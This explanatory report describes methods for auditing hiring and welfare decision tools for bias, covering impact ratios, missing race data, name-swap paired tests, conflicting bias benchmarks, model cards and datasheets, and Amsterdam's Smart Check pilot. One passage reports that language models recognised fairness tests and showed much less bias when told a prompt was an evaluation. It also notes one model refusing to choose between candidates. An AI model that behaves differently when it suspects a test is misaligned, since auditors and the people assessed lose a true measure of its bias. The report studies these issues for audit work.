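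Auditors often leave out the smallest groups, which can affect the results for everyone else. BABL AI calculated no ratio for any group that made up less than 2% of the applicants. One such group, 729 Native American women, had the highest selection rate of any combination of race and sex, at 66.7%. Because the auditors left them out, they compared the other groups with white women, whose rate was 59.8%. This gave Asian women a ratio of 0.87. Measured against Native American women, their ratio would have been 0.78, below the four-fifths line, and Asian men and Black men would also have fallen just below it. It can be reasonable to ignore a rate based on so few people, but whoever sets the exclusion rule then influences which groups pass.

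### People whose race nobody recorded

The largest gap in the pymetrics data is race, which was missing for 59.83% of applicants. In 2020, pymetrics told Wilson and colleagues that more than 75% of players completed its voluntary survey on race and sex. Employers could choose not to let pymetrics ask, so much of the missing information probably comes from employers' decisions rather than applicants' refusals. In BABL AI's audit, 200,486 applicants, about three in ten, had no recorded race or sex.

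Bommasani and colleagues expect the missing records to make their totals too low, since some affected applicants went uncounted and some positions had too few known applicants to test. The totals probably are too low, but the ratios could be too high or too low. Suppose that 40% of group B state their group, and the tool selects 50% of them, compared with 60% of group A. The measured ratio is 0.83. If the tool selected only 40% of the group B members who didn't answer, the group's true selection rate is 44% and the true ratio is 0.73. If it selected 60% of them, the true ratio is 0.93. An auditor can't tell which ratio is right without knowing which of the applicants who didn't answer belong to group B.

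Some characteristics go almost entirely unmeasured. BABL AI's summary lists nine, including age, disability, religion and national origin, for which pymetrics had calculated no ratios. The datasets that researchers use to study fairness in hiring software also have gaps. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they mainly describe US citizens and the early stages of hiring, so researchers can learn little from them about how employers make the final choice.

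An auditor can try to infer a missing characteristic, for example by estimating race from surnames and addresses. Errors in the estimates usually make a gap look smaller, because they mix the groups together. Suppose a tool selects 60% of group A and 42% of group B, a ratio of 0.70. If 10% of the people labelled A really belong to B, and 30% of those labelled B really belong to A, the auditor will see:

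rate for people labelled A = 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 42% = 58.2%

rate for people labelled B = 0.7 × 42% + 0.3 × 60% = 47.4%

The measured ratio is 0.81, so the tool passes. This assumes that the mislabelled people had the same chances as the rest of their true group. If Black applicants with surnames common among white people also tend to have different schooling, the error could be larger or could even exaggerate the gap. BABL AI's criteria require a company that infers race to justify its method and include the resulting uncertainty in the impact ratios. pymetrics didn't need to do either, because it used only what applicants had reported.

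Asking people directly is more accurate, but it requires holding sensitive information that applicants may fear an employer will use against them. pymetrics reduced that risk by asking applicants after they played the games and keeping the answers out of the model's inputs. An employer may also prefer not to collect this information, because the ratio calculated from it could be embarrassing. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage vendors from collecting or sharing such data.

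US policy is moving towards less data collection. A July proposal from EEOC (2026) would end the EEO-1 report, in which companies with at least 100 employees state the make-up of their workforce each year. Seyfarth, a law firm, notes that the commissioners approved the proposal by two votes to one, and that one commissioner defended collecting the data as a way to detect disparate impact. The report counts employees, not applicants, so it can't be used to calculate a tool's selection rates. The agency's plan to rescind the Uniform Guidelines matters more to auditors. National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected a final decision to rescind them in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, although other agencies could continue to apply them. The law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that an agenda doesn't change existing law. Auditors could still calculate impact ratios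 without the guidelines, but only from records of who applied, and Constangy's *The Big Ten* describes a separate proposal to drop the accompanying record-keeping requirements.

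## Audits that change one detail of a case

Unlike an outcome audit, a paired test doesn't need real applicants or a record of their race or sex, because the auditor supplies the cases and decides which group each one appears to come from. Joe Collier's check at St George's used a single pair, but an employer can run thousands before the tool assesses anyone. The employer also doesn't have to wait to see how people perform in the job, since the auditor checks only whether the tool treats two versions of a case alike.

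### Actors, letters and software

Riach and Rich's *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place* traces the method to Britain in the 1960s, when the researcher W. W. Daniel sent matched actors to apply for the same jobs and homes. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman later objected that nobody could show objectively that two testers differed only in race. Heckman added that audit agencies might have coached their testers to find discrimination.

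In 1969 Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke used letters instead of actors. According to the encyclopedia entry *Correspondence Tests*, they applied for jobs under English names such as John Robinson, West Indian names such as Errol Gardiner and Indian names such as Santokh Singh. Identical letters would have revealed the experiment, so they wrote different ones and regularly swapped them between the names. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) used the same idea in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answering newspaper job adverts in Boston and Chicago. This is the experiment mentioned earlier, which found 50% more callbacks for White names.

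An auditor can submit the same text to software twice, changing only the name. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) defines discrimination against a single application as a case where the employer would have answered differently under the other name. An employer who has read one version can't judge the other as if seeing it for the first time, so researchers can only estimate how often employers discriminate in this way across many applications. Software can score both versions of every application, so an auditor can see which scores change with the name.

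### Measuring the gap

For each case, the auditor subtracts one score from the other, then averages the differences:

average gap = sum of (score of version B − score of version A) ÷ number of pairs

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences ÷ √(number of pairs)

Suppose 400 pairs have an average gap of 0.5 points and the differences have a standard deviation of 4. The margin of error is about 0.4, so the true gap is probably between 0.1 and 0.9. If the auditor had instead compared 400 men with 400 different women, and scores within each group had a standard deviation of 15, the margin would have been about 2.1, too large to distinguish a 0.5-point gap from zero.

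The formula assumes that every pair is independent, which is often untrue. The 24,024 pairs that Gao and colleagues used came from 6,006 job adverts, with four pairs for each advert. If the differences for the same advert had a correlation of 0.5, the pairs would carry only as much information as about 9,600 independent ones, which is 24,024 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.5). An auditor can allow for this by treating each advert, or each original application, as one cluster.

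Finding no gap between two versions of a case proves little if the tool didn't detect the changed detail. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues therefore asked their models to state each invented applicant's race and sex. In most cases, the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran checked their test by planting disparities of known size in the rankings of emergency patients. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08. The second estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so their test could reliably find large disparities but not small ones.

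### What a name carries and what it leaves alone

A name "rarely points to one clean attribute" (*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, 2026). First names go out of fashion, so they suggest a person's age, and many suggest social class. If all the Black names in a test sound working-class and all the White names sound middle-class, the auditor can't tell which difference affected the tool's output. The 1969 experiment had a similar problem. Most adult Indians and West Indians in Britain were then first-generation immigrants, so an employer might have reacted to the assumption that an applicant had been schooled abroad. Auditors can reduce the problem by using many names from each group that suggest a mix of ages and classes.

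Auditors can also signal a person's group in other ways, but the results may depend on the signal. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three language models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's race by name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. Names and earlier conversations produced almost no average gap between Black and White users, while dialect and labels often produced one. For GPT-5.2's legal advice, even the direction of the gap depended on the signal. These models were advising people rather than assessing them, but the finding is still a good reason for auditors to try more than one signal.

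A bigger limitation is that changing the name leaves everything else in the application as it was. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, measured what this can miss. They used a language model to write recommendation letters for invented applicants, then asked real hiring managers to judge three sets of documents:

| Set | Name | Letter written for |
|---|---|---|
| A | Man's | A man |
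| B | Woman's | A man |
| C | Woman's | A woman |

Comparing A with B is an ordinary paired test, and it showed no significant gap in pay or hiring. Comparing A with C adds the effect of the letters, and here the managers assigned men 21% higher pay. A paired test that changed only the names would have missed this gap.

Deleting names from résumés doesn't remove other signals of race. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added membership of a college alumni group to anonymised résumés. Language models treated applicants differently depending on whether the college was historically Black or mainly White, though the colleges' prestige may also have affected the results.

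A model can also recognise someone's background without acting on it. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave nine models résumés that differed only in a passage about community work and interests. The models identified the intended ethnic background about 76% of the time overall, and every time when the clues were explicit. Yet when the models scored the résumés for a job, any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points out of 100.

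### Cases that don't resemble real ones

Auditors often invent short, tidy cases, sometimes with a language model's help. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) used a language model to write cases covering 70 kinds of decision. Such cases can make a model look less biased than it is. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested showed little bias in simple prompts, and the gaps mentioned earlier appeared only after the researchers added a real company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10%.

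Starting from real applications helps, but the auditor has to remove details that would contradict the changed one. Gaebler and colleagues obtained applications for teaching jobs from a Texas school district. Before giving each applicant a new name, they changed pronouns, replaced the applicant's college and removed mentions of a husband or wife.

Even audits that use realistic documents cover only part of hiring. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) cites a review of more than 100 field experiments on racial discrimination in hiring. Only 13 of them followed applicants as far as a job offer, and those 13 showed substantial further discrimination after the callback.

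A model may also recognise the test. *Computer says 'no'* (2023), an early audit of ChatGPT, listed as an advantage of testing software instead of recruiters that the software would not detect the test. Three years later, the models Vohra and Ravikiran tested nearly always recognised an obvious test. How often models recognise a disguised test is harder to measure, because the result depends on how the researcher asks. Given a list of possible purposes, the models labelled 70% of the disguised racial comparisons as fairness tests, but the list evidently suggested that answer, since they also chose it for 74% of comparisons that involved no racial difference.

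An audit may measure too little bias if its purpose is obvious to the model. In *Value Leakage* (2026), which did not involve assessing people, telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced their bias. This also suggests that the models had not been treating the unlabelled prompts as tests.

### Passing one audit and failing the other

The model in the earlier example ignored sex but marked down part-time work. Swapping a man's name for a woman's does not change its output, so it passes a paired test, but it still recommends 80% of men and 20% of women, an impact ratio of 0.25.

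A biased tool can also pass an outcome audit. Suppose it takes five points off every application with a woman's name, but the women who apply have records worth five points more on average than the men's, with the same spread. The two groups then have the same scores and selection rates, but a paired test would reveal the five-point penalty.

Gaebler and colleagues ran both kinds of audit on the same 801 applications. When they compared outcomes using a cut-off of 4 out of 5, GPT-3.5 recommended White applicants more often than Black or Hispanic ones. With a cut-off of 5, it recommended minority applicants more often, and the outcome figures are imprecise. In the paired test, it gave the same application a higher score under a minority name. The paired result and the outcome result at a cut-off of 4 can both be true because real applicants differ in more than their names.

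Both audits can miss the same fault. If changing the name raises half the scores by six points and lowers the other half by six, the average gap is zero and the selection rates may match, yet many people's results depend on their names. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) describes this kind of harm in hiring that relies on AI-written résumé summaries. An auditor can look for it by counting how many decisions change in either direction when the name changes. In Gao and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the net gap was 2.12 percentage points, but the two names got different answers in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs, or 5.8%. Some of those differences may be random, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. An auditor can measure that variation by submitting identical copies.

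### Ten instruments, ten models

Researchers have turned paired tests and other probes into ready-made instruments that give a model a bias score. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten of these instruments on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. All ten measured gender bias about occupations. One had the model choose between equally qualified candidates, another had it describe imaginary people, and a third tested whom it took "he" or "she" to refer to in a sentence.

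Eight instruments detected bias. The other two found almost none, because the models had learned to give neutral answers to such direct questions. To see whether the eight agreed about which models were most biased, the researchers calculated Kendall's W. It starts by adding up the ranks that each model received:

W = 12 × S ÷ [m² × (n³ − n)]

Here, m is the number of instruments, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank total and the average total. With three instruments and three models, identical rankings give totals of 3, 6 and 9, so S is 18 and W is 1. If each model comes first once, second once and third once, every total is 6 and W is 0.

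The eight instruments' rankings of the models had a W of 0.07, below the average of about 0.12 expected from random rankings. In random shuffles, 83% produced at least as much agreement (p = 0.83). The calculation covered nine models and excluded Claude Sonnet 4, which refused to choose between candidates. With so few models, W had to exceed 0.23 to be significant, so the result rules out strong agreement but not weak agreement.

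To test whether the models were too alike to rank, Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models with a wider range of abilities. Some instruments became more consistent, as measured by splitting each instrument's questions in half and comparing the two sets of results on a scale where 1 is perfect. The persona-writing instrument rose from 0.39 to 0.71, and BiasLab, which the researchers had designed themselves, rose from 0.11 to 0.22. But the instruments' rankings still didn't agree with one another, even for the six weaker models alone (W = 0.11, p = 0.68).

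Guey and colleagues conclude that the instruments probably measure different things. The evidence only partly supports this, because BiasLab remained very noisy. Even if it measured the same thing as the persona instrument, the two could correlate at no more than √(0.71 × 0.22), or about 0.40. The two most consistent instruments were also missing from this check.

The direction of the bias depended on the task. When the models had to choose a candidate, they mostly favoured women. BiasLab, which makes a model agree or disagree with set statements, also found a bias towards women. But when the models wrote freely about imaginary people, they followed the usual stereotypes. The split was even sharper for social class, where the models picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 forced choices but still wrote mildly stereotyped descriptions.

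Forbidding a neutral answer can also create an apparent gap between groups. When Chen and Xiao made their models choose between résumés, the models mostly picked whichever came first, and the results implied a selection ratio of 0.39 for one comparison with Anglo applicants. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons, and the apparent disparity disappeared.

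### Comparing products

A buyer choosing the less biased of two products could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which test they used. These are the scores of two of the models that Guey and colleagues tested. A positive score means the model favoured men or followed stereotypes, a negative score means it favoured women, and zero means it had no overall leaning.

| Model | Choosing a candidate | Interpreting pronouns | Describing people |
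|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.00 | +0.83 | +0.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.62 | +0.11 | +0.16 |

Mistral Large had the most neutral score of any model on the first test and the most stereotyped score on the other two. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise either Mistral Large or a competing model as less biased by choosing which test to report.

The scores are also imprecise, because each instrument had only 12 to 40 questions. A standard formula estimates how many times longer a test must be to raise its consistency from r to a target t:

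lengthening needed = t × (1 − r) ÷ [r × (1 − t)]

The candidate-choice instrument has 12 questions and r = 0.56, and would need about 38 questions to reach r = 0.8. The persona instrument would need about 248, and BiasLab about 1,000.

A buyer can treat a published score as a warning about the kind of bias the instrument measures, but it is a poor basis for choosing between similar products. It is better to run both products on the same realistic applications, using the buyer's own instructions and cut-off, and to calculate a margin of error for the difference in their results. Guey and colleagues also recommend reporting refusals separately. If an auditor counts refusals as neutral, a model that declines to answer will look unbiased.

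### Auditing one decision at a time

An average gap doesn't tell a rejected applicant whether the tool would have accepted them under another name. In August 2026, Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, described a method that applies the paired test to each real decision. The auditor changes the features that reveal a protected characteristic to those of the favoured group, scores the case again and calculates:

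shift = actual score − score after the change

The method flags a decision if the change moves the score across the cut-off. In one example, a rejected woman's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3, enough to accept her. The method also estimates how much each characteristic contributed, but it uses a simplified copy of the model. In this case, the estimates for sex, age and race added up to only about 21.5 points of the 38-point rise.

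Barach tested the method on two public datasets, US census records and COMPAS scores. On the census data, 8.0% of 14,653 decisions changed, including 0.9% that went from rejection to acceptance. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts found 55% of these wrongly rejected people, while choosing cases by group membership found 6%. A randomly chosen changed decision had a larger shift than a randomly chosen unchanged one 96.3% of the time.

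These figures don't measure how well the method would find decisions that an independent check had identified as biased, because Barach counts a decision as biased if it changes in this same test. An auditor who has both scores can already see every rejection that would have become an acceptance. These make up 0.9% of decisions, so reviewing all of them is less work than reviewing 5% and misses none.

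Barach also did not test a real hiring tool. In the census data, an income above $50,000 stood in for advancing to the next stage. Barach trained the scoring models and gave them protected characteristics as inputs, which many commercial tools leave out. If a tool has no such input, the auditor must decide which other features to change.

When Barach corrected every flagged decision in the census data, the impact ratio for women rose from 0.08 to 0.45, still far below four-fifths. Much of the remaining gap came from features that Barach classed as merit, such as education and weekly working hours. An auditor who instead classed working hours as a proxy for sex would flag a different set of rejections using the same method.

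## Written records of how a tool was built

Someone building or auditing a tool decides whether working hours count as merit or as a proxy for sex. The scores alone don't show who decided, which options they rejected, or whether they noticed they had a choice. Developers can write these things down as they work, and researchers and testing bodies have designed several kinds of record for this purpose.

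### What goes into each record

In the shortest record, the developer names the construct and the target and gives reasons for thinking that the target tracks the construct in every group. This record can reveal a bad target before anyone trains a model.

A *datasheet* describes the training data. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed that dataset creators answer a standard set of questions about their data. According to the machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the questions cover the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning and labelling, suitable uses, distribution and maintenance. A datasheet for Rotterdam's fraud model could have shown under contents that only 52 people in the data were under 27, and under collection it could have distinguished people the city investigated after a tip from people it picked at random.

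Documentation of a whole dataset can still hide a weak part of it. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examined a collection of extreme speech from four countries. The collection's documentation was otherwise exemplary, but a description of all four countries together doesn't reveal that the people who labelled the Kenyan examples agreed little more often than chance would produce (a kappa of 0.13).

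A *model card* describes the finished model. The original template, which *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) reproduces, has entries for the intended uses, the cut-offs, and results for single groups and for combinations of groups, such as Black women. A model card could reveal that a model makes more errors for one group, but it is much less likely to reveal a bad target, because developers usually measure errors against that same target.

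A decision log lists each choice with its date, the alternatives, their results by group, the reason and the person responsible. If a company ran 28 evaluations and published the best, a complete log would include the other 27. In the earlier example, busy recruiters raised the cut-off from 50 to 70, and the impact ratio fell from 0.82 to 0.42. A log would show when the ratio fell and whether anyone had calculated it.

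A validity report presents the evidence that, for one stated purpose, scores mean what their users think they mean. Under professional testing standards in the United States, this should include several kinds of evidence, such as whether the test's content matches the job and whether scores relate to later performance. Such a report could reveal that a tool ranks people consistently but on something irrelevant. Neither of the outside studies of the pymetrics games looked for this evidence.

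### A record for a hospital tool

Suppose a developer fills in a short record for an invented tool that selects patients for extra nursing care:

| Entry | Developer's answer |
|---|---|
| Construct | Need for extra care |
| Target | Total medical costs next year |
| Reason for the target | Every patient has a cost record, and sick people cost more |
| Do equally sick patients cost the same in each group? | Not checked |
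| Alternatives tried | None |
| Training data | 60,000 insured patients, 12% from group B |
| Results by group | At the median score, average costs are 5,100 in group A and 5,000 in group B |
| Cut-off | Top 3%, because the nurses can take 1,800 patients |
| Validity evidence | Scores predict costs well; no comparison with health |

The entries that would go into a datasheet or a model card show no problem, because group B is well represented and the score predicts costs almost equally well for both groups. The fourth entry should have stopped the tool. The hospital already has the diagnoses needed to fill the gap, and might find that patients with four chronic conditions cost 12,000 on average in group A and 9,000 in group B. The developer would then have to change the target or explain why the hospital should treat group B as less sick.

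The entry about validity could also have caught the fault, but only after the developer had built the model. Neither entry helps unless someone can refuse approval while the answer is "not checked". At St George's, a committee approved the admissions program although staff did not know what it contained. The form's fourth question is there because researchers have already found the fault in real software, and a fixed list of questions may miss a fault that nobody has seen before.

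### How complete published records are

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) checked the cards of 500 popular models that classify a text's sentiment as positive, negative or neutral. Four people looked for 39 pieces of information on each card. They found nothing on bias, risks and limitations in 96% of the cards, and nothing on the training data in 68%.

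These percentages give a rarely used model the same weight as a popular one. The 100 most popular models accounted for more than 99.99% of downloads, and more popular models tended to have fuller cards, so a typical user probably sees a fuller card than the averages suggest. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that about 60 of 100 Hugging Face cards mentioned bias and fairness, often superficially. That figure is higher than the earlier one, but the two studies sampled different models, so the difference isn't evidence that cards have improved. More than 90 of the 100 cards covered technical matters such as the model's architecture.

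Dataset documentation has similar gaps. *CroissantMiner* (2026) cites an analysis of submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which only 40% of dataset papers addressed ethical concerns. Few of the models and datasets in these studies are used to assess people for jobs or benefits, and vendors may give their customers more complete documentation than they publish.

A complete card can also describe a poor test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes scores for how fully developers report their evaluations, warns that developers may present a high score as proof that the evaluation was good. Kadasi and colleagues tested the models whose cards reported results, and about 88% did worse than reported. They call this overstatement, but they rarely knew which data the developers had used, and an honestly reported result can be lower on different data. A buyer still has good reason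 to repeat the test on its own cases.

Public registers show whether an authority uses a tool at all. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers in 2020, with entries on each system's purpose, data, human oversight and risks, and the British government has a standard form for similar records. A resident can use a register to find out that software helps to decide benefit claims, and whom to ask about it. But an entry for the hospital tool that gave its purpose as "finding patients who need extra care" and left out the target would not reveal the tool's main fault.

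### What readers and writers notice

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether a datasheet changes what engineers notice. Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers a sample of 171 photographs and asked them to think aloud while planning a face-recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops. About 89% of the photographs appeared to show white people and 71% showed men. Eleven of the engineers, assigned at random, also received a datasheet disclosing that the photographs came from a heavily white and male source.

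Seven of these 11 raised an ethical problem before the interviewer asked any questions, compared with four of the 12 who had no datasheet. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to datasheets about 15% of the time. Five of the 11 with a datasheet and four of the 12 without one raised biased training data in particular, so the datasheet made little difference to how many engineers noticed the imbalance it disclosed.

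One engineer dismissed much of the datasheet as irrelevant, then reached a question about whether anyone had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs. The answer was no, and the engineer said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". This is only one person's reaction, but readers may pay more attention to an admitted gap than to a paragraph of description.

Filling in a datasheet doesn't guarantee reflection either. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* reports that 14 practitioners at a large technology company who answered datasheet questions did not connect the questions with responsible AI and wanted the work automated wherever possible. Software can easily count rows and blanks, but it can't reconstruct a developer's reasons for choosing a target.

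*From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres et al., 2026) reviewed 59 publications on dataset documentation, 51 of which proposed a tool or framework. Thirty of the 51 did not mention consulting the people affected, such as users, during the design. The proposals generally included no evidence that the tools made datasets more transparent or developers more accountable. So the objection that such paperwork changes nothing is still largely unanswered, although the missing evidence doesn't show that the objection is right.

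Less is known about buyers. In Kadasi and colleagues' study, models with fuller cards were downloaded more (a correlation of 0.62), but developers may document models more thoroughly when they are already popular. The correlation between a card's completeness and the model's performance was never above 0.23, so a buyer who takes a thorough card as a sign of a good model will often be wrong.

### 488 questions about a recruitment tool

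Lawyers and engineers have begun to write much more detailed forms. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) present a toolkit they developed with staff at a bank. It turns the technical file that EU law requires into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. The toolkit is for companies that build a recruitment tool on another company's language model without training the model further.

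The toolkit's questions about the target cover what the system's objective is, how the system computes it and why the developer chose it. Its questions about test data cover whether the CVs resemble those of real applicants, which languages the tool supports, how the developer chose the correct answers, and what expertise the data's labellers had. Drawing on their experience of assessing companies' software, Hasan, Brown and colleagues add in *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments* that test data should include people's self-identified race and sex, with enough people in each relevant group.

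Another question is which features of a candidate the developer assumes will predict job performance. One suggested form of evidence is an ablation test, in which the developer removes a detail from a CV and rescores the CV. In the earlier example of the model that ignored sex, removing part-time work from an application would raise the predicted rate from 44% to 56%, past the 50% cut-off.

For a model bought from another company, the toolkit includes questions about whether the developer can see the whole computation, including the parts that model performs, and what could cause errors in the tool if the model fails or changes. A good answer would include the model's exact version and a plan for retesting when the supplier updates it.

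Punzi and colleagues haven't yet tested the toolkit with users. Because it is long, a developer could write a sentence under every question and give the choice of target no more thought than the file format of the CVs. Whoever approves the tool would need to know which answers should block its release.

### What testing found that the documents missed

The AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, is a long questionnaire covering fairness, reliability and four other areas. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) used it on software that recognises emotions in faces. The software was originally part of an art installation in which viewers' expressions change the course of a film. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) describes an earlier trial, in which the software fell short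 even in the areas examined closely. Nobody maintained the original code any more, so for the second trial Autischer and colleagues rebuilt the model to match its documented behaviour.

The documents concentrated on accuracy. The rebuilt model chose the right one of four emotions 54% of the time, about twice as often as guessing would. But when the researchers examined its probabilities, it typically gave its chosen emotion only about 27%, barely above the 25% of an even split. They also measured entropy, which is highest when a model considers every option equally likely:

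entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

The maximum entropy for four options is ln 4, or 1.39, and the model's value was 1.38. An employer that planned to send uncertain cases to a human reviewer could hardly have used this model, because its probabilities barely separated clear cases from doubtful ones. The original model may have behaved differently, since two models with the same accuracy can produce different probabilities. But the experiment shows that an accuracy figure can't reveal this fault.

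The catalogue's questions on fairness revealed that the image collections had no labels for race, sex or age, so nobody could have calculated results by group. The researchers added these labels with software that guesses them from faces, which is less reliable than asking people. They then enlarged the dataset and trained a new model, which was 68% accurate. Its reported average confidence was 78.7%, so it was probably overconfident by about ten percentage points, but the researchers counted the higher confidence as an improvement.

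The new model was right for more than 68% of people under 70 but only 45.6% of those aged 70 or over. Autischer and colleagues still concluded that it met the catalogue's fairness criteria, because they could find no more training images of older people, who were not the installation's main audience. They noted that anyone using the model for another purpose would first need to solve this problem.

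The people who built the system also decided which gaps were acceptable, which is the usual objection to self-description. But they published the figure for older people, so a hospital or employer considering the model could reject their conclusion. The exercise also changed the system, which partly answers the complaint that such records are useless paperwork, although these researchers had set out to improve it. Forster, Autischer and colleagues (2026), in *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation*, acknowledge that using the catalogue requires a lot of documentation, and recommend technical tests alongside it.

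### Trade secrets and unknown training data

A vendor can publish its tool's target, cut-off and error rates by group without revealing the code or weights, which it may have good reason to protect. UnitedHealth openly said that its software predicted cost, and that was enough to suggest what researchers should check. A vendor can also show a fuller file to an auditor or regulator in confidence, as pymetrics did with its source code. These options address vendors' common objection that detailed records would give away trade secrets. Confidentiality already limits what others can learn from past mistakes. For example, Hasan and colleagues had to invent the examples in their article because they had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients.

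Secrecy is harder to overcome when a tool relies on a general-purpose language model. Punzi and colleagues point out that the model's maker only has to give companies that build on it high-level information about its data and development, while regulators can get more. A company can try to negotiate for the rest, but a small software firm has little bargaining power with a large AI developer. Even the original model card template includes the caveat that details of the training data "may not be possible to provide".

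A datasheet for such a model will therefore have large gaps. Tests of the finished tool can only partly make up for them, because they can't trace a difference in results between groups to the training text, and they cover only the groups and cases that the testers thought to include. The other records depend less on the model's maker. An employer or its software vendor can still write down what the score should measure, keep the prompts and cut-offs it tried, and compare the scores with how well people later do the job.

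## Trials before a tool is used

An organisation can try out a tool in stages to learn how it will treat future applicants, which even a complete record of the tool's development can't show. If the tool proves faulty, the organisation can stop the trial before many people are affected.

### From old cases to live decisions

The first stage is a test on *held-out* cases, past cases that the developer kept out of the training data. It shows whether the patterns the model learned also hold for cases it wasn't trained on. But held-out cases come from the same records as the training data, so they have the same faults. If officials investigated only people they suspected, the held-out cases include only those people.

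In *silent running*, the tool scores new applications as they arrive, but staff decide them as usual, without seeing the scores. An analyst can then count the applicants the tool would have selected and examine the cases where it disagreed with the staff. Someone must then determine which was right, preferably without knowing whether the tool or a colleague flagged the applicant. Silent running can't show how staff will act once they see the scores.

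A limited *pilot* can show how a tool affects decisions, because the scores influence real decisions about a small number of people. Assigning applications at random to the old process or the new one gives the clearest comparison, because both then handle similar people in the same months.

The organisation should decide beforehand which results would end the trial, such as a tool that wrongly flags one group 1.25 times as often as another. Otherwise, people who have spent years on the project may settle on whichever measure makes it look good. The criteria also determine how many applicants the trial needs, a question on which auditors have had little guidance, according to *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023). For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, a standard formula is:

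people needed per group = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If a tool wrongly flags 10% of one group and 13% of another, the trial needs about 1,770 people from each.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam went through most of these stages with Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, which the city began designing in 2019. Caseworkers check each application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of its investigations, and screen applications with less bias than its caseworkers did. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of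 debt collection.

The model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy". It learned from 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation. The 15 features included earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It also chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace more easily than most. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

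Most of the detailed results come from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains. The city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures, but the differences did not change the main findings.

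### The first model and its correction

In a "pre-pilot", the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports give four measures of how the first model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
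| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The city had chosen the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged. By the false positive rate, which leaves out people who did need investigating, they were 70% more likely. The gap is smaller on the city's measure because about 60% of non-Dutch applicants counted as needing investigation, compared with 47% of Dutch applicants. By the second measure, Dutch applicants fared worse, because flags on them were more often wrong.

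The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

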